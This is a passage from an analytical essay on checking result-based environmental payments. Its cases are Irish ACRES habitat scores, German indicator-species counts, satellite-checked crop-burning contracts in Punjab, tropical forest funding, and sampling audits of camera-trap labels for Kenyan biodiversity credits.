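The Irish method grew out of a scheme in the Burren, a limestone region in the west. According to the Burren Programme, an adviser visited each eligible field every year and scored it from 0 to 10 on nine weighted criteria, including grazing level, dead vegetation, bare soil, encroaching scrub and weeds. Fields that scored 6 or more earned a payment, while those that scored 5 earned one only in the first two years. Payments ranged from €8 to €180 a hectare, depending on the score and the size of the farm. The programme's staff reviewed every score, and government inspectors checked many.

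The national Agri-Climate Rural Environment Scheme (ACRES), which began in 2023, is much larger than the Burren Programme, which had assessed 11,000 hectares. ACRES had about 53,600 participants in February 2026, according to Agriland's *DAFM revises some ACRES terms and conditions* (2026). The agriculture minister told Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2024), that assessors had scored 1.1 million hectares in about a year, a quarter of the country's productive land.

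ACRES has two streams. The Co-operation stream covers eight areas of high environmental value and pays by score for all forage land entered there. Farmers elsewhere join the General stream and choose from a list of actions, a few of which pay by score.

In the Co-operation areas, a local project team maps the habitats, draws the field boundaries and assigns one of ten scorecards to each field, according to an answer to the Oireachtas (2023). The farmer's adviser then scores the field in summer. Plant species, vegetation structure and wetness raise the score, while exposed soil and damaging activities lower it. All advisers had to attend field training every year from 2023 to 2025, but only new advisers had to attend in 2026, according to Agriland's *DAFM issues update on scorecard training for ACRES advisors* (2026).

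The table gives the yearly rates per hectare in the Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine's *Agri-Climate Rural Environment Scheme (ACRES)*. Commonage is land, often on hills, that several farmers share.

| Score | Co-operation | Low-input grassland (General) | Commonage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| 4 | €150 | €250 | €60 |
| 5 | €175 | €275 | €70 |
| 6 | €205 | €300 | €90 |
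| 7 | €250 | €325 | €115 |
| 8 | €300 | €350 | €145 |
| 9 | €350 | €375 | €180 |
| 10 | €400 | €400 | €220 |

These payments depend on the condition of the land rather than on how much it improves. A farmer therefore cannot gain by damaging a field before joining, whereas a refrigerant plant could gain by inflating its baseline. But the scheme also pays for habitat that would have been in good condition anyway.

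### What one extra point is worth

A 10-hectare field in the Co-operation stream that deserves a 7 should earn €2,500 a year, and falsely scoring it 8 would raise the payment to €3,000. Under the honesty condition, the chance of an inspection must be at least the €500 gain divided by what the farmer loses if an inspector exposes the false score.

Agriland's *94% of ACRES scorecards submitted by deadline* (2026) reports the department's sanctions for a missing scorecard, which show how much a farmer might lose for a false one. In the Co-operation stream, the field earns nothing that year. In the General stream, it earns nothing that year or for the rest of the contract, and the department may reclaim earlier payments. The table applies both sanctions to a false score in the Co-operation stream, on the assumption that the lie affects one year of a five-year contract and inspectors always detect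 it.

| If caught, the farmer loses | Inspection rate to deter a false 8 (true score 7) | Inspection rate to deter a false 4 (true score 3) |
|---|---|---|
| The excess payment | 100% | 100% |
| The field's payment for the year | 17% | 100% |
| The field's payments for all five years | 4% | 100% |

A field that deserves a 3 earns no payment, so a farmer who falsely reports a 4 can lose only the payment gained by the false report on that field. To deter this, inspectors would need to check every false 4. A larger penalty would have to include a fine or reduce payments on the farmer's other fields.

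The department's *Farmers Charter of Rights 2023-2027* (2024) sets a minimum ground inspection rate of 5 per cent a year for two other parts of ACRES, landscape actions and small capital works such as ponds. If inspectors checked scores at the same rate, a farmer caught claiming the false 8 would have to lose €10,000 for the penalty to deter the claim. Only the five-year sanction is that severe. Deterring the false 4 would take a loss of €30,000, more than four times the most a Co-operation farmer can earn from scores in a year.

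In the General stream, the jump in payment at a score of 4 is even steeper. Moving from 3 to 4 on low-input grassland adds €250 a hectare, while each further point adds only €25. If scores are inflated, it is most likely from 3 to 4.

The department imposes severe sanctions for failures that are easy to prove. It ended about 50 farmers' contracts because they had not completed compulsory training, and farmers who fail to submit soil test results or an exemption form can lose their contract and have to repay everything. An inflated score is harder to prove because the adviser can say that the field was in better condition when it was scored.

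The Co-operation stream caps score payments at €7,000 a year, which also limits cheating. A farmer with 28 hectares at a score of 7 has already reached the cap and would be paid no more for an 8, whether the score is false or real. Brendan Dunford, who used to manage the Burren Programme, argues strongly against such caps, according to Agriland.

### An adviser with two jobs

The adviser prepares the farmer's application, suggests ways to raise the habitat score and then awards that score. Farmers pay for the scoring, as the Irish Farmers' Association notes in *Farmers must not be penalised for late submission of ACRES scorecards*. Of the 45,650 contracts active in October 2023, 28,945 needed scorecards from advisers, according to figures given to the Oireachtas (2023).

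An adviser who scores a client's land has the same conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors faced, and a low score may also suggest that the adviser's own advice has failed. Advisers may not score their own land or a relative's, but they may score a client's, according to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022). The department tells farmers who are unhappy with a score to contact the scorer (Irish Farmers Journal, *Contact your scorer, farmers unhappy with ACRES scores told*), who on private land is the adviser they pay.

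Suppose that a generous score keeps a client who will pay the adviser €400 a year for three more years. If inspectors recheck 5 per cent of scores, the adviser must expect to lose at least €24,000 when caught for the risk to offset the €1,200 in fees. Losing the department's approval could cost a busy adviser that much. But if the only penalty falls on the farmer, the adviser risks little beyond losing the client. The IFA has complained of a similar mismatch with late scorecards, where farmers lose money because their advisers were too busy.

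Scoring is better arranged on commonage, where project teams or contractors hired by the department do it, so the scorer does not depend on the farmer for work. Extending this to private land would mean replacing advisers on most of the 76,500 scorecards that the department issued in 2026. A cheaper option is for the project teams, which already train the advisers, to rescore a random 5 per cent of scorecards, about 3,800 a year, without seeing the original scores.

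### Disagreement and inflation

Two honest people can score the same field differently if they visit in different weeks or disagree about how much scrub is too much. How often this happens in Ireland is unclear, because the Burren Programme's account of its reviews does not give the number of scores that staff changed, and comparable figures for ACRES are lacking.

If inspectors didn't penalise differences of one point, in order to protect honest farmers, they would also excuse a lie worth €500 a year on the 10-hectare field. It would be better to judge advisers on an average, as accuracy pay did in Gujarat. Suppose the differences between an honest adviser's scores and an inspector's average zero, with a standard deviation of one point. Over 25 fields, the average difference would have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Although no single score would prove dishonesty, an adviser who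 added a point to every field would stand out clearly.

No clear public evidence shows whether Irish advisers inflate scores. The Burren Programme reports that the average score on 147 farms rose from 6.61 in 2010 to 7.43 in 2019 and treats this as proof of its environmental benefit. The land may well have improved, since farmers had a reason to improve it and staff reviewed the scores. But scores would also rise if advisers became more lenient, and the programme's figures include no comparison with similar farms outside it. Independent surveyors whose results did not affect payments could settle the question.

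ACRES could also check whether unusually many fields score exactly 4, then compare those scores with independent scores for the same fields. The Gujarat trial did this with readings just below the limit.

### Counting flowers in Baden-Württemberg

Baden-Württemberg has paid farmers for species-rich grassland since 2000. The payment depends on how many species from an official list of indicator plants grow in a meadow. In the 2014–2020 programme, the state paid €230 a hectare for four of these species and €260 for six, according to the EU CAP Network's *FAKT* (2023). More than 5,000 farmers enrolled over 20,000 hectares. According to NABU Baden-Württemberg's *Artenreiches Grünland* (2024), a federal scheme now pays for four species, and the state pays a supplement for six.

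Two people are more likely to agree on whether a meadow contains a particular flower than on the meadow's general condition. The flower's presence is also easier to prove, because a photograph can show it. Under the 2026 rules published by ISIP (2026), a German agricultural information service, farmers must record the species every year on every parcel they claim for, and the only accepted proof is photographs tagged with their location. An Irish score may require a whole field to be free of weeds or bare soil, which a photograph cannot show.

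The photographs make claims harder to falsify, since a cheat needs a real plant in the right place, and they let officials check claims from an office. But they also make honest claims more work. A farmer with ten parcels and six species on each might have to take 60 photographs a year, all while the plants are recognisable. A farmer could also sow the listed plants, and the photographs would then be genuine even if the meadow was no richer in other wildlife.

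Without current inspection and error rates for the scheme, it is not possible to say whether photographs have reduced false claims. The 2014–2020 payments show how much inspection the scheme would have needed if it had not used photographs. A farmer who claimed four species on a 5-hectare meadow with only three would have gained €1,150. If a caught farmer lost only that €1,150, inspectors would have had to check every claim to deter cheating. An additional fine of the same amount would have halved the share of claims they needed to check.

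A farmer with four species who claimed six would have received only €150 more. An inspection rate of 12 per cent would have deterred the false claim if the farmer lost the whole €1,300 when caught.

### Weather and slow change

A farmer can manage a field well and still lose a point in a drought. On the 10-hectare Irish field, a drop in score from 7 to 6 costs the farmer €450 a year. Farmers do not know their rate until the adviser has scored the land, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Field scoring leaves farmer ACRES payments uncertain*. ACRES requires only three assessments in five years, so one bad summer could affect two years' payments.

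Improvement can also take longer than a contract lasts. The 147 Burren farms gained 0.82 points in nine years, or about one point every eleven years. They started with fairly good scores, and poorer land may improve faster. Even so, a lenient adviser could raise a farm's score by as much as a decade of the farmer's work might.

Feng and Judd model how setbacks change the best payment schedule. Land quality in their model runs from 0 to 1, and in the version with setbacks it has a 50 per cent chance each year of falling by 0.05. The principal then does best by paying more at most levels of quality, and the landholder works harder, because earlier gains no longer last by themselves.

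Feng and Judd compare landholders who differ in patience, valuing a euro due next year at between 80 and 96 cents today. At 80 cents, €100 due in five years is worth €33 now, compared with €82 at 96 cents. The principal has to promise the less patient landholder more and still gets less effort at most levels of quality.

A schedule that pays nothing until quality is fairly high suits patient landholders better. When Feng and Judd replaced it with one that rises linearly from zero, the impatient landholder worked harder at almost every quality level, but the patient one did so only when quality was below about 0.2. For farmers who need the money soon, this favours paying something for early progress. ACRES pays nothing below a score of 4.

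The model assumes that landholders are indifferent to risk and cannot refuse the contract, so it does not show how much extra a cautious farmer would want to be paid before joining. Where an adviser reports the land's quality, raising the payment per point to make up for setbacks also increases the gain from each point falsely added to the score.

### Paying partly for actions

Paying farmers partly for actions reduces both their risk and their gain from cheating. The Burren Programme split its payments roughly equally between actions and scores. The table compares the Co-operation rates on the 10-hectare field with a scheme that halves those rates and adds a fixed €1,250 a year for work an inspector can see, such as clearing scrub.

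| | Scores only | Half for actions |
|---|---|---|
| Payment at a score of 7 | €2,500 | €2,500 |
| Loss if bad weather costs a point | €450 | €225 |
| Gain from a false extra point | €500 | €250 |
| Gain from a real extra point | €500 | €250 |
| Inspection rate needed if a cheat loses the year's whole payment | 17% | 9% |

The lower inspection rate is enough only if a farmer caught cheating loses the action payment as well as the score payment. Otherwise the required rate is 17 per cent again. Splitting the payment also halves the reward for real improvement, and someone still has to check that the farmer did the work.

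White and Hanley describe two studies that help show when a mixture makes sense. Melkonyan and Taylor (2013) found that paying for outcomes is best on US ranchland if the regulator can monitor its condition perfectly, but that regulating inputs or sharing costs may work better if monitoring is imperfect. Derissen and Quaas (2013) found that a mixture is best when the farmer knows more than the regulator about how well the land responds to conservation work. Both conditions hold in Irish habitat schemes, since scores are imperfect and farmers know their own fields.

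ACRES includes a fixed payment of €50 a hectare on the first 20 hectares, whatever the score, and the rates given earlier include it. If fields scoring below 4 also receive this payment, a false score of 4 gains the farmer only €100 a hectare on those hectares, not €150. If a farmer who is caught also forfeits the fixed payment, the inspection rate needed to deter the false score falls from 100 to 67 per cent.

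### Paying for a predicted result

Bartkowski, Droste and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing result-based agri-environmental payments by means of modelling*, propose removing the weather risk by paying farmers for the result that a computer model predicts. The agency would enter data on soil, climate, landscape and crops into the model. The model would estimate the effect of each possible action on each field, and the agency would base its offers on those estimates. A farmer could compare the offers in an app, choose one and receive a guaranteed payment for carrying it out.

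The same action would earn a farmer more on a field where the model predicted a greater benefit. Inspectors would only have to confirm that the farmer had planted the hedge or reduced the ploughing, not measure the effect on the soil. Bartkowski and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hypothetical example about soil functions, which are hard to measure across a large area.

Under this design, the agency bears the risk that the result never appears. The agency also loses one advantage of paying for results, because a farmer who discovers a better method earns nothing for it until someone adds that method to the model.

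Farmers may also know where the model is wrong. Suppose it predicts that a strip of grass will keep 10 kilograms of phosphorus out of a river on either of two fields, and the agency offers €300 for each strip. On the first field, the strip would actually stop 15 kilograms but cost the farmer €350 in lost crops. On the second, it would stop 5 kilograms and cost €250. The model is right on average, but the farmer accepts only the second offer, so the agency pays twice what it intended for each kilogram. This can happen without anyone lying, and checking that the strip is in the right place would not reveal it.

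Bartkowski and colleagues would set a limit on the model's uncertainty before using it and keep testing its predictions against environmental monitoring. A model that is accurate for the whole region can still overestimate results on the fields that farmers enrolled. To detect this, the agency would need to measure results on a random sample of those fields.

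## Satellite-checked payments: crop burning in Punjab and tropical forests

If a satellite can measure the outcome, participants don't have to report anything, so they have no report to falsify. The principal can check every field instead of a sample, without relying on an adviser or auditor. The main weakness is then the software that interprets the images. Its errors can deny payment to people who earned it and pay people who did not, and participants may learn which of their actions it fails to detect.

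A trial in the Indian state of Punjab gives an idea of how large these errors can be. It paid farmers based on field visits and used satellites only to estimate the effect, so researchers could compare the two measurements.

### Paying farmers not to burn straw

Farmers in northern India have only a few weeks to clear rice stalks before they sow wheat. Many burn the stalks, although a court banned this in 2015, and the smoke drifts over Delhi. Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Money (Not) to Burn*, tested whether payments could persuade farmers to stop. Their 2019 trial covered 1,668 farmers in 171 villages, which they assigned at random to three groups:

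- In 51 villages, farmers received no offer.
- In 58 villages, farmers could sign a standard contract. It paid 800 or 1,600 rupees an acre (about $10 or $20) once an inspector had confirmed that they had burned none of their rice plots.
- In 62 villages, the contract was worth 800 rupees an acre in total, but farmers received a quarter or half of it at the start and kept that money even if they burned.

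Renting a baler to bundle the straw for removal cost about 1,000 rupees an acre, so the 800-rupee contracts did not cover the full cost.

Burning is hard to detect once a farmer has tilled the soil, so farmers had to phone for an inspection after clearing the stalks and at least four days before sowing. A fire on any plot, even an accidental one, cost the farmer the whole conditional payment. There was no fine, so a farmer who had burned lost nothing by asking for an inspection and hoping to pass. *Detecting Crop Burning in India using Satellite Data* (Walker, Moscona and colleagues, 2022) reports that inspectors found signs of burning on 52 of the 321 plots farmers offered for inspection.

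| | No contract | Standard contract | Part paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers who passed inspection | – | 8% | 19% |
| Farmers with no burned plots, according to satellites | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Farmers who said they used a baler | 20% | 17% | 30% |
| Average payment per acre, in rupees | 0 | 106 | 311 |

Jack and colleagues estimate that the contracts with an advance raised the share of farmers who burned nothing by 7.7 percentage points. Baler use rose enough to account for all of this increase. The standard contract had no detectable effect, so its payments went to farmers who would not have burned anyway.

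The advance contracts cost about 4,050 rupees ($51) for each acre they kept from being burned, including the advances paid to farmers who burned anyway. The cost per life saved was $3,600 to $5,400, according to the published article.

### Why an advance can help

If a farmer expects to receive a promised payment b with probability t, the promise is worth t × b to the farmer. Paying u of this in advance, unconditionally, lowers the reward for not burning to t × (b − u), so the advance helps only if it raises t or relieves a shortage of cash.

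Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a promise to pay 800 rupees for not burning will be kept. The promise is then worth 320 rupees to the farmer. If paying 200 of the 800 in advance raises that chance to 85 per cent, the remaining 600 is worth 510. The farmer then has a stronger reason not to burn, even though the conditional payment is smaller.

Before the trial, only 13 per cent of farmers in these villages said they entirely trusted the government, and 7 per cent said the same of non-governmental organisations. In a later survey of farmers who had signed contracts, 85 per cent of those with a standard contract said they had trusted that they would be paid if they complied. The figure was about 7 percentage points higher for contracts with an advance, even among farmers who burned and never received the second payment.

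That difference is too small to explain the result by itself. If those percentages measured each farmer's t, the standard 800 rupees would have been worth 680, and the 600 rupees left after a 200-rupee advance would have been worth only about 550. The survey took place months after the payments, so it may overstate how much farmers trusted the promise when they decided whether to burn. But the advance worked no better for farmers who were especially distrustful or short of cash before the trial. Jack and colleagues accept that trust cannot be the whole explanation.

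Doubling the promised payment increased compliance less than paying part of the money in advance. Ten per cent of farmers offered 1,600 rupees under the standard contract complied, compared with 18 to 19 per cent under the two advance contracts. But the trial was too small to compare individual versions of the contract precisely.

### What the satellites could detect

Walker and colleagues combined images from two sets of satellites. PlanetScope photographed each plot in fine detail about every two days. Sentinel-2 passed over only about once a week but also recorded infrared light, which helps distinguish burned soil. The researchers used 441 burned and 240 unburned plots, testing their software on each plot after training it on all the others. At the setting with the highest overall accuracy, the software classified 82 per cent of plots correctly.

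Most errors arose because a burned field looks much like any other tilled field within a few days. Cloud and haze hid the average plot from PlanetScope for up to eight days, and haze is more likely when burning is heaviest. Cloud shadows can also look like burn scars.

Ground visits have a similar timing problem. The researchers made unannounced spot checks for half the farmers in every village, visiting one plot per farmer. These visits could prove that a plot had burned, but a plot without signs of fire might burn the next day, or might already have been burned and tilled. They therefore took their unburned examples only from plots that farmers had offered for inspection.

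If payments depended on a satellite map with a published observation period, farmers could also avoid detection and still be paid by burning after the last image. *Calibrated Weak Supervision for Post-Harvest Burned-Cropland Mapping Under Label Scarcity* (2026), for example, maps burned cropland in Punjab in 2024 from Sentinel-2 images that end in early November, although the fire records it uses continue until late November.

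### How errors weaken a payment

Suppose the principal pays b for every field that the software classifies as unburned. An unburned field passes with probability a and a burned one with probability e. Not burning costs the farmer c. A farmer who does not burn expects ab − c, and one who burns expects eb, so not burning is at least as good when

b(a − e) ≥ c, or b ≥ c ÷ (a − e).

If a is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the payment must be at least c ÷ 0.7, about 43 per cent more than the farmer's cost. The table uses a cost of 1,000 rupees an acre and includes the two settings that Walker and colleagues tested. The first setting has the highest overall accuracy, and the second makes errors about equally common for burned and unburned plots.

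| | Unburned plots that pass | Burned plots that pass | Payment needed | Average paid per unburned acre | Average paid per burned acre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 90% | 20% | 1,430 | 1,290 | 290 |
| Punjab, highest accuracy | 63.2% | 8.6% | 1,830 | 1,160 | 160 |
| Punjab, balanced errors | 76.2% | 21.5% | 1,830 | 1,390 | 390 |

Both Punjab settings require the same payment, because a − e is almost identical. The first costs the principal about 230 rupees an acre less than the second, whether or not the farmer burns, but it rejects 37 per cent of honest claims, compared with 24 per cent under the second. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a payment scheme's setting.

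Requiring every plot to pass would make wrongful refusals more common. If errors on different plots are unrelated, an honest farmer with two plots would pass only 40 per cent of the time at the first setting and 58 per cent at the second. Paying for each plot separately would avoid this. A fine f for failing would raise the incentive to (b + f)(a − e), but honest farmers would also have to pay it whenever the software wrongly failed them.

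Wrongful refusals also damage trust, because the farmer cannot easily tell an error from a broken promise. Suppose a farmer thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the payer is honest, and that a dishonest payer would pay nobody. With a at 0.9 and e at 0.2, the payment must be about 1,680 rupees to persuade this farmer not to burn. If the farmer complies and is refused, he or she will see only a 36 per cent chance that the payer is honest, and the payer would have to offer almost 4,000 rupees the next year.

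An appeal could prevent some of this damage, but the evidence disappears quickly. The Punjab software used images up to mid-December, by which time an inspector would probably find only a tilled field, so farmers would need to request a visit or take dated photographs before tilling. The photographs would have to show a cleared field, since a farmer could photograph standing stalks and then burn them. If appeals corrected every wrongful refusal and never helped a farmer who had burned, the payment needed at the highest-accuracy setting would fall from 1,830 to about 1,090 rupees.

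### Estimating a programme's effect from images

The same errors make a successful programme look less effective than it is. If a contract raises the share of unburned fields by 10 percentage points, the share that the software classifies as unburned rises by only 10 × (a − e) percentage points, or about 5.5 at the Punjab settings.

Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, show that this problem affects a common research method. Researchers train software to predict the outcome from images, then compare its predictions for people inside and outside the programme. About half the papers that used such data in leading general economics journals from 2015 to 2024 took this approach. In the basic case, this method understates the programme's effect unless the images predict the outcome perfectly.

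Their alternative starts with fields where researchers have both the outcome and the image, and measures how burning changes the image. It then works out how much less burning would explain the difference in images between villages with and without contracts. In an Indian anti-poverty trial with known outcomes, the method used outcomes from fewer than half the areas and gave results close to those from the full data.

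In Punjab, offering any contract raised the share of unburned fields by an estimated 7.5 percentage points under the usual method and 14 points under the alternative. Dividing 7.5 by the 0.546 difference in pass rates also gives about 14. If the correction also applies to the advance contracts, they cost about half as much per acre saved as originally estimated. However, the 14-point estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of almost 30 points.

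The alternative method assumes that burning changes the images in the same way in both sets of data, and that a contract affects the images only by changing whether farmers burn. These assumptions are plausible in the trial, because the satellite result did not affect anyone's payment. If it had, farmers with contracts would have had a reason to till immediately after burning or to burn under cloud. More of their burned fields would then have been classified as unburned, and the method would have exaggerated the programme's success. A scheme that bases payments on satellite results therefore needs new ground checks to see whether the error rates of those results have changed.

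### Paying countries for standing forest

Clearing a forest usually leaves a longer-lasting mark than burning straw, so satellites have more time to record it. Brazil launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility in November 2025 to pay countries for keeping tropical forest standing. The facility links payments to satellite measurements of forest cover in up to 74 countries, according to Werden, Löfqvist and colleagues in *Technology should support, not sideline, locally driven conservation and restoration monitoring*. Paying for the forest that remains avoids the baseline problem of the HFC-23 credits, because it requires no estimate of how much a country would otherwise have cleared, but it also means paying for forest that nobody was going to clear.

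The 2025 design proposed paying about $4 a year for each hectare of forest and deducting the payment for at least 100 hectares for each hectare cleared. At those rates, a country with 10 million hectares of forest would earn $40 million a year before deductions, and clearing 20,000 hectares would reduce that by at least $8 million.

In such a large forest, even a low rate of false alarms is expensive. Suppose the map detects 80 per cent of clearing but wrongly marks one in a thousand standing hectares as cleared. It would show 16,000 hectares of real clearing and about 10,000 hectares of false clearing, so the deduction would be $10.4 million. The incentive to protect a hectare would still be about $320, because false alarms are rare for any given hectare. But the country would lose about $4 million a year for clearing that never happened.

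Appeals can also bias the payment if only the country can challenge the map, because it will dispute false alarms but not missed clearing. In this example, successful appeals would reduce the recorded loss to 16,000 hectares, 4,000 below the true figure, and the fund would overpay the country by $1.6 million. The fund could avoid this by letting outsiders report missed clearing, or by checking a random sample of places and correcting the total for both kinds of error.

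### What governments can still influence

A government may be able to influence which map the facility uses, even though it cannot block a satellite's sensor as officials in Xi'an blocked their air monitors. At the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, Indonesia asked the facility to recognise national forest monitoring systems, according to Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026). A national agency may know its forests better than a foreign mapping team, but if its map determines the payment, the government is again reporting its own result. In the example, reporting 15,000 cleared hectares instead of 20,000 would increase the government's payment by $2 million.

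Outsiders could test such a map if the data were public. Carbon Brief notes that people who try to download Indonesia's forest data have faced threats of prison. A fund that accepts national maps could require governments to publish the underlying data and pay an independent team to check randomly chosen locations.

Governments also have an interest in how the fund defines forest. Suppose land counts as forest if trees cover at least 30 per cent of it. Loggers could thin a hectare from 90 per cent cover to 35 without reducing the payment. A higher threshold would discourage this but exclude naturally open woodland. A separate deduction for degradation, meaning damage that leaves some forest standing, would also help, but only if the fund can detect the damage. Negotiators have yet to agree on how to monitor and penalise degradation, according to *Fondo para proteger los bosques tropicales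 cumple un año* (Koop, 2026).

### Whether the money will arrive

The original plan was to raise $125 billion, with $25 billion in long-term loans from governments and philanthropies and $100 billion from private investors. The facility would invest this money, mainly in bonds, use the returns to pay its lenders, and pay forest countries from what was left. Global Forest Coalition's *The Clock is Ticking for TFFF* (2026) calls the facility a "false solution", partly because it relies on private investment.

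Its organisers are now promoting a $50 billion first version. Paying $4 on each of a billion hectares would take $4 billion a year. That is 3.2 per cent of a $125 billion fund but 8 per cent of a $50 billion one, and the fund must also pay its lenders. A smaller fund would probably have to pay a lower rate or cover less forest.

By mid-November 2026 the facility had raised $7.8 billion in pledges towards a target of $10 billion for the year. The UK promised a £400 million loan in September, according to the World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026). Norway's loan of up to $3 billion depends on the facility reaching the target by the end of the year. Indonesia says it will invest $1 billion once Brazil moves ahead with its contribution.

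Koop reports that the facility has a provisional charter and a board, with the World Bank as its trustee and host. It is expected to begin operating in 2027 but to make no payments before 2028. Forest countries therefore have the same problem as the Punjab farmers, since they must give up income from clearing land before they know whether they will be paid. A small early payment might make the promise more believable, although the Punjab trial is weak evidence for how a government would respond.

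### What canopy images miss

Satellite images show little of what lives below the treetops. Werden and colleagues point out that remote sensing cannot reliably detect selective harvesting, livestock in the forest or the hunting of animals that spread seeds. Hunters could remove most of the large animals from a forest without reducing the payment for it. Trees that depend on those animals might then fail to reproduce, but the canopy could look healthy for years.

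People on the ground can find some of this damage, and they don't always cost more than technology. In Panama, recording birds automatically at 64 sites for a year cost about $105,000, compared with $88,000 for counts by a local technician and a doctoral student. In Indonesia, a company quoted $12,100 to scan 130 hectares from the air with lasers, enough to employ a local field team of up to five people for about a year. These are only two cases, and neither involves satellites, which can cover a whole country far more cheaply than a field team.

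Satellite monitoring and field visits work well together. Werden and colleagues found that fewer than 2 per cent of 130 reforestation organisations relied on remote sensing alone. A forest fund could use satellites to measure canopy everywhere and send teams to a random sample of sites to look for hunting, grazing and missing species. As in the Gujarat trial, the fund would need to choose and pay these teams itself and back-check some of their surveys.

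## Auditing wildlife records for biodiversity credits in Kenya

Automatic cameras can record many of the animals that satellites miss, but someone still has to identify the animal in each photograph. Biodiversity credit schemes pay landowners partly based on these identifications, so a wrong species name can change a payment. One site can produce tens of thousands of photographs, more than experts can check. Scheme operators have to decide which ones to check and how much to pay while the rest are unchecked.

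### From a photograph to a payment

Plan Vivo's *Methodology and Data Protocol* (2026) describes one such scheme. Plan Vivo certifies conservation and restoration projects, and it calls its biodiversity credits certificates. A computer program picks random sampling points within each habitat, with new points every year. The project sets up cameras, microphones or other digital recorders there. Software or a person labels each record with a species, and experts independent of the project check a required share of the labels. An approved data company then calculates five measures:

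- the number of species detected
- species diversity, which also depends on how evenly the records divide among the species
- how distantly related the species are
- the health of the vegetation, from satellite images
- how well the patches of natural habitat connect, which the company measures only every five years

The formula for diversity uses each species' share of the records, p:

diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p).

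Four species with equal shares of the records score 4. If one species makes up 97 per cent of the records and the other three make up 1 per cent each, the score is about 1.2.

Plan Vivo adds up the yearly percentage changes in the five measures. A restoration project earns one certificate per hectare for each percentage point gained. If diversity rises from 5 to 5.5 on a 1,000-hectare site and nothing else changes, the 10 per cent gain earns 10,000 certificates. Under Plan Vivo's *PVBC Calculation Protocol*, the project then subtracts an allowance for any damage it has displaced to other land and puts a fifth of the remainder into a reserve. If the allowance is 10 per cent, the project can sell 7,200 certificates.

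Adding up yearly percentage changes can produce a gain when diversity has not increased overall. If diversity falls from 5 to 4 and then returns to 5, the changes are −20 and +25 per cent, which add up to a gain of 5 percentage points. Comparing each year directly with the baseline would avoid this.

A conservation project earns 20 certificates per hectare each year for maintaining its original biodiversity score. It earns 18 if the score drops by 10 points, and none if the score drops further. For a 1,000-hectare site close to that limit, slightly inflating the score could be worth 18,000 certificates.

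### Inflated diversity without fraud

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) studied 33,403 camera records from Kenya that had both submitted labels and experts' corrections. The diversity score was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 with the corrected ones, so the errors had inflated the score by 65 per cent.

This is evidence of labelling error, not fraud, because honest mistakes also tend to raise diversity. Suppose a camera takes 1,000 photographs, all of zebras, so the true diversity score is 1. If software mislabels 50 of them as five other species, with ten photographs assigned to each, the score rises to 1.32.

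The study replayed old records and did not validate any credit or payment. Its scores also differ from those Plan Vivo would use because they include some categories that are not species and pool all the records. Plan Vivo removes cattle and other livestock, calculates diversity separately for each broad group, such as birds or large mammals, and then adds the results.

The payment for restoration depends on how the score changes from year to year, so an inflated score doesn't necessarily inflate the payment. Errors that inflated the score by 65 per cent every year would cancel out, but errors would inflate the payment if a project labelled its first year carefully and later years carelessly. A project could also gain by missing species in the first year and recording them later, much as a refrigerant plant could gain from a high baseline. Plan Vivo guards against one version of this problem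 by requiring a project that adopts a new recording technology to run the old one alongside it for at least a year.

### Choosing which records to check

The programme can base payments on its own estimate of the score, which the auditor makes from a sample of checks, instead of setting an audit rate that deters lying. A carbon registry could similarly base payments on its own stove survey.

Lin and colleagues' method groups the records by submitted label to estimate the error rate, and by both label and camera station to estimate diversity, because errors cluster at particular stations. The auditor then uses the checks made so far to predict the errors in each group, and checks more records where a correction is likely to change the result.

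Suppose a site has 500 records labelled zebra and 100 labelled lion, and the auditor expects 10 per cent of the zebra labels and half of the lion labels to be wrong. The method weights each group by its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors, which is 0.3 for zebras and 0.5 for lions. The weights are 150 and 50, so the next check has a one in four chance of falling on a lion record, compared with one in six under uniform sampling.

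When estimating diversity, the auditor also has to consider which species a mislabelled animal might really be. A record of a species with share p counts for ln(1/p) in the calculation. That is 0.9 for a species with 40 per cent of the records, 1.2 for one with 30 per cent and 9.2 for one with 0.01 per cent. Confusing the two common species therefore hardly affects the estimate, but labelling a common animal as the rare species affects it a great deal.

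### Correcting for uneven sampling

If the auditor checked lion labels more often and simply counted the errors, the estimated error rate would be too high. Lin and colleagues avoid this by starting from the predicted total and adding a correction based on each check:

correction = (result − prediction) × records in the group ÷ chance of choosing the group.

The result is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is correct. For a lion record, the multiplier is 100 ÷ 0.25, or 400. If the prediction is 0.5, a wrong label adds 200 to the predicted total and a correct label subtracts 200.

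A single estimate is very rough, but the estimates are right on average. Poor predictions make them more variable but do not bias them. Suppose 80 of the lion labels are wrong instead of the predicted 50, while the prediction for zebras is correct. A lion check then adds 120 to the prediction on average, and one check in four is of a lion record, so the average estimate is 30 higher than the prediction, or 130, which is the true number of errors.

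The method also makes some of its choices uniformly, so the auditor never entirely ignores a group whose labels seem reliable.

### Stopping at any time

An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is reliable for a sample size fixed in advance. If an auditor recalculates it after every check and stops when the result looks convenient, each recalculation adds another chance of error. This matters when the participant pays the auditor and wants the audit to stop at a high score.

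Lin and colleagues use intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. The method works like a series of bets in which, for each possible value of the score, one imaginary gambler bets that the true score is higher and another bets that it is lower. If the value is correct, the bets are fair or slightly unfavourable, so each gambler's chance of ever growing their money 44-fold is at most about one in 44. The auditor rules out a value once either gambler does so. The remaining values form the interval, and the chance that it ever excludes the true score is at most 4.5 per cent.

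The table shows the median number of checks in 100 simulated audits of the Kenyan records. The target was to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points, or the diversity score to within 5 per cent.

| Method | Checks for the error rate | Checks for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| More checks where corrections matter most | 603 | 1,625 |
| Uniform sampling, same type of interval | 814 | 2,550 |
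| Earlier method with uniform sampling | 4,021 | Over 10,000 |

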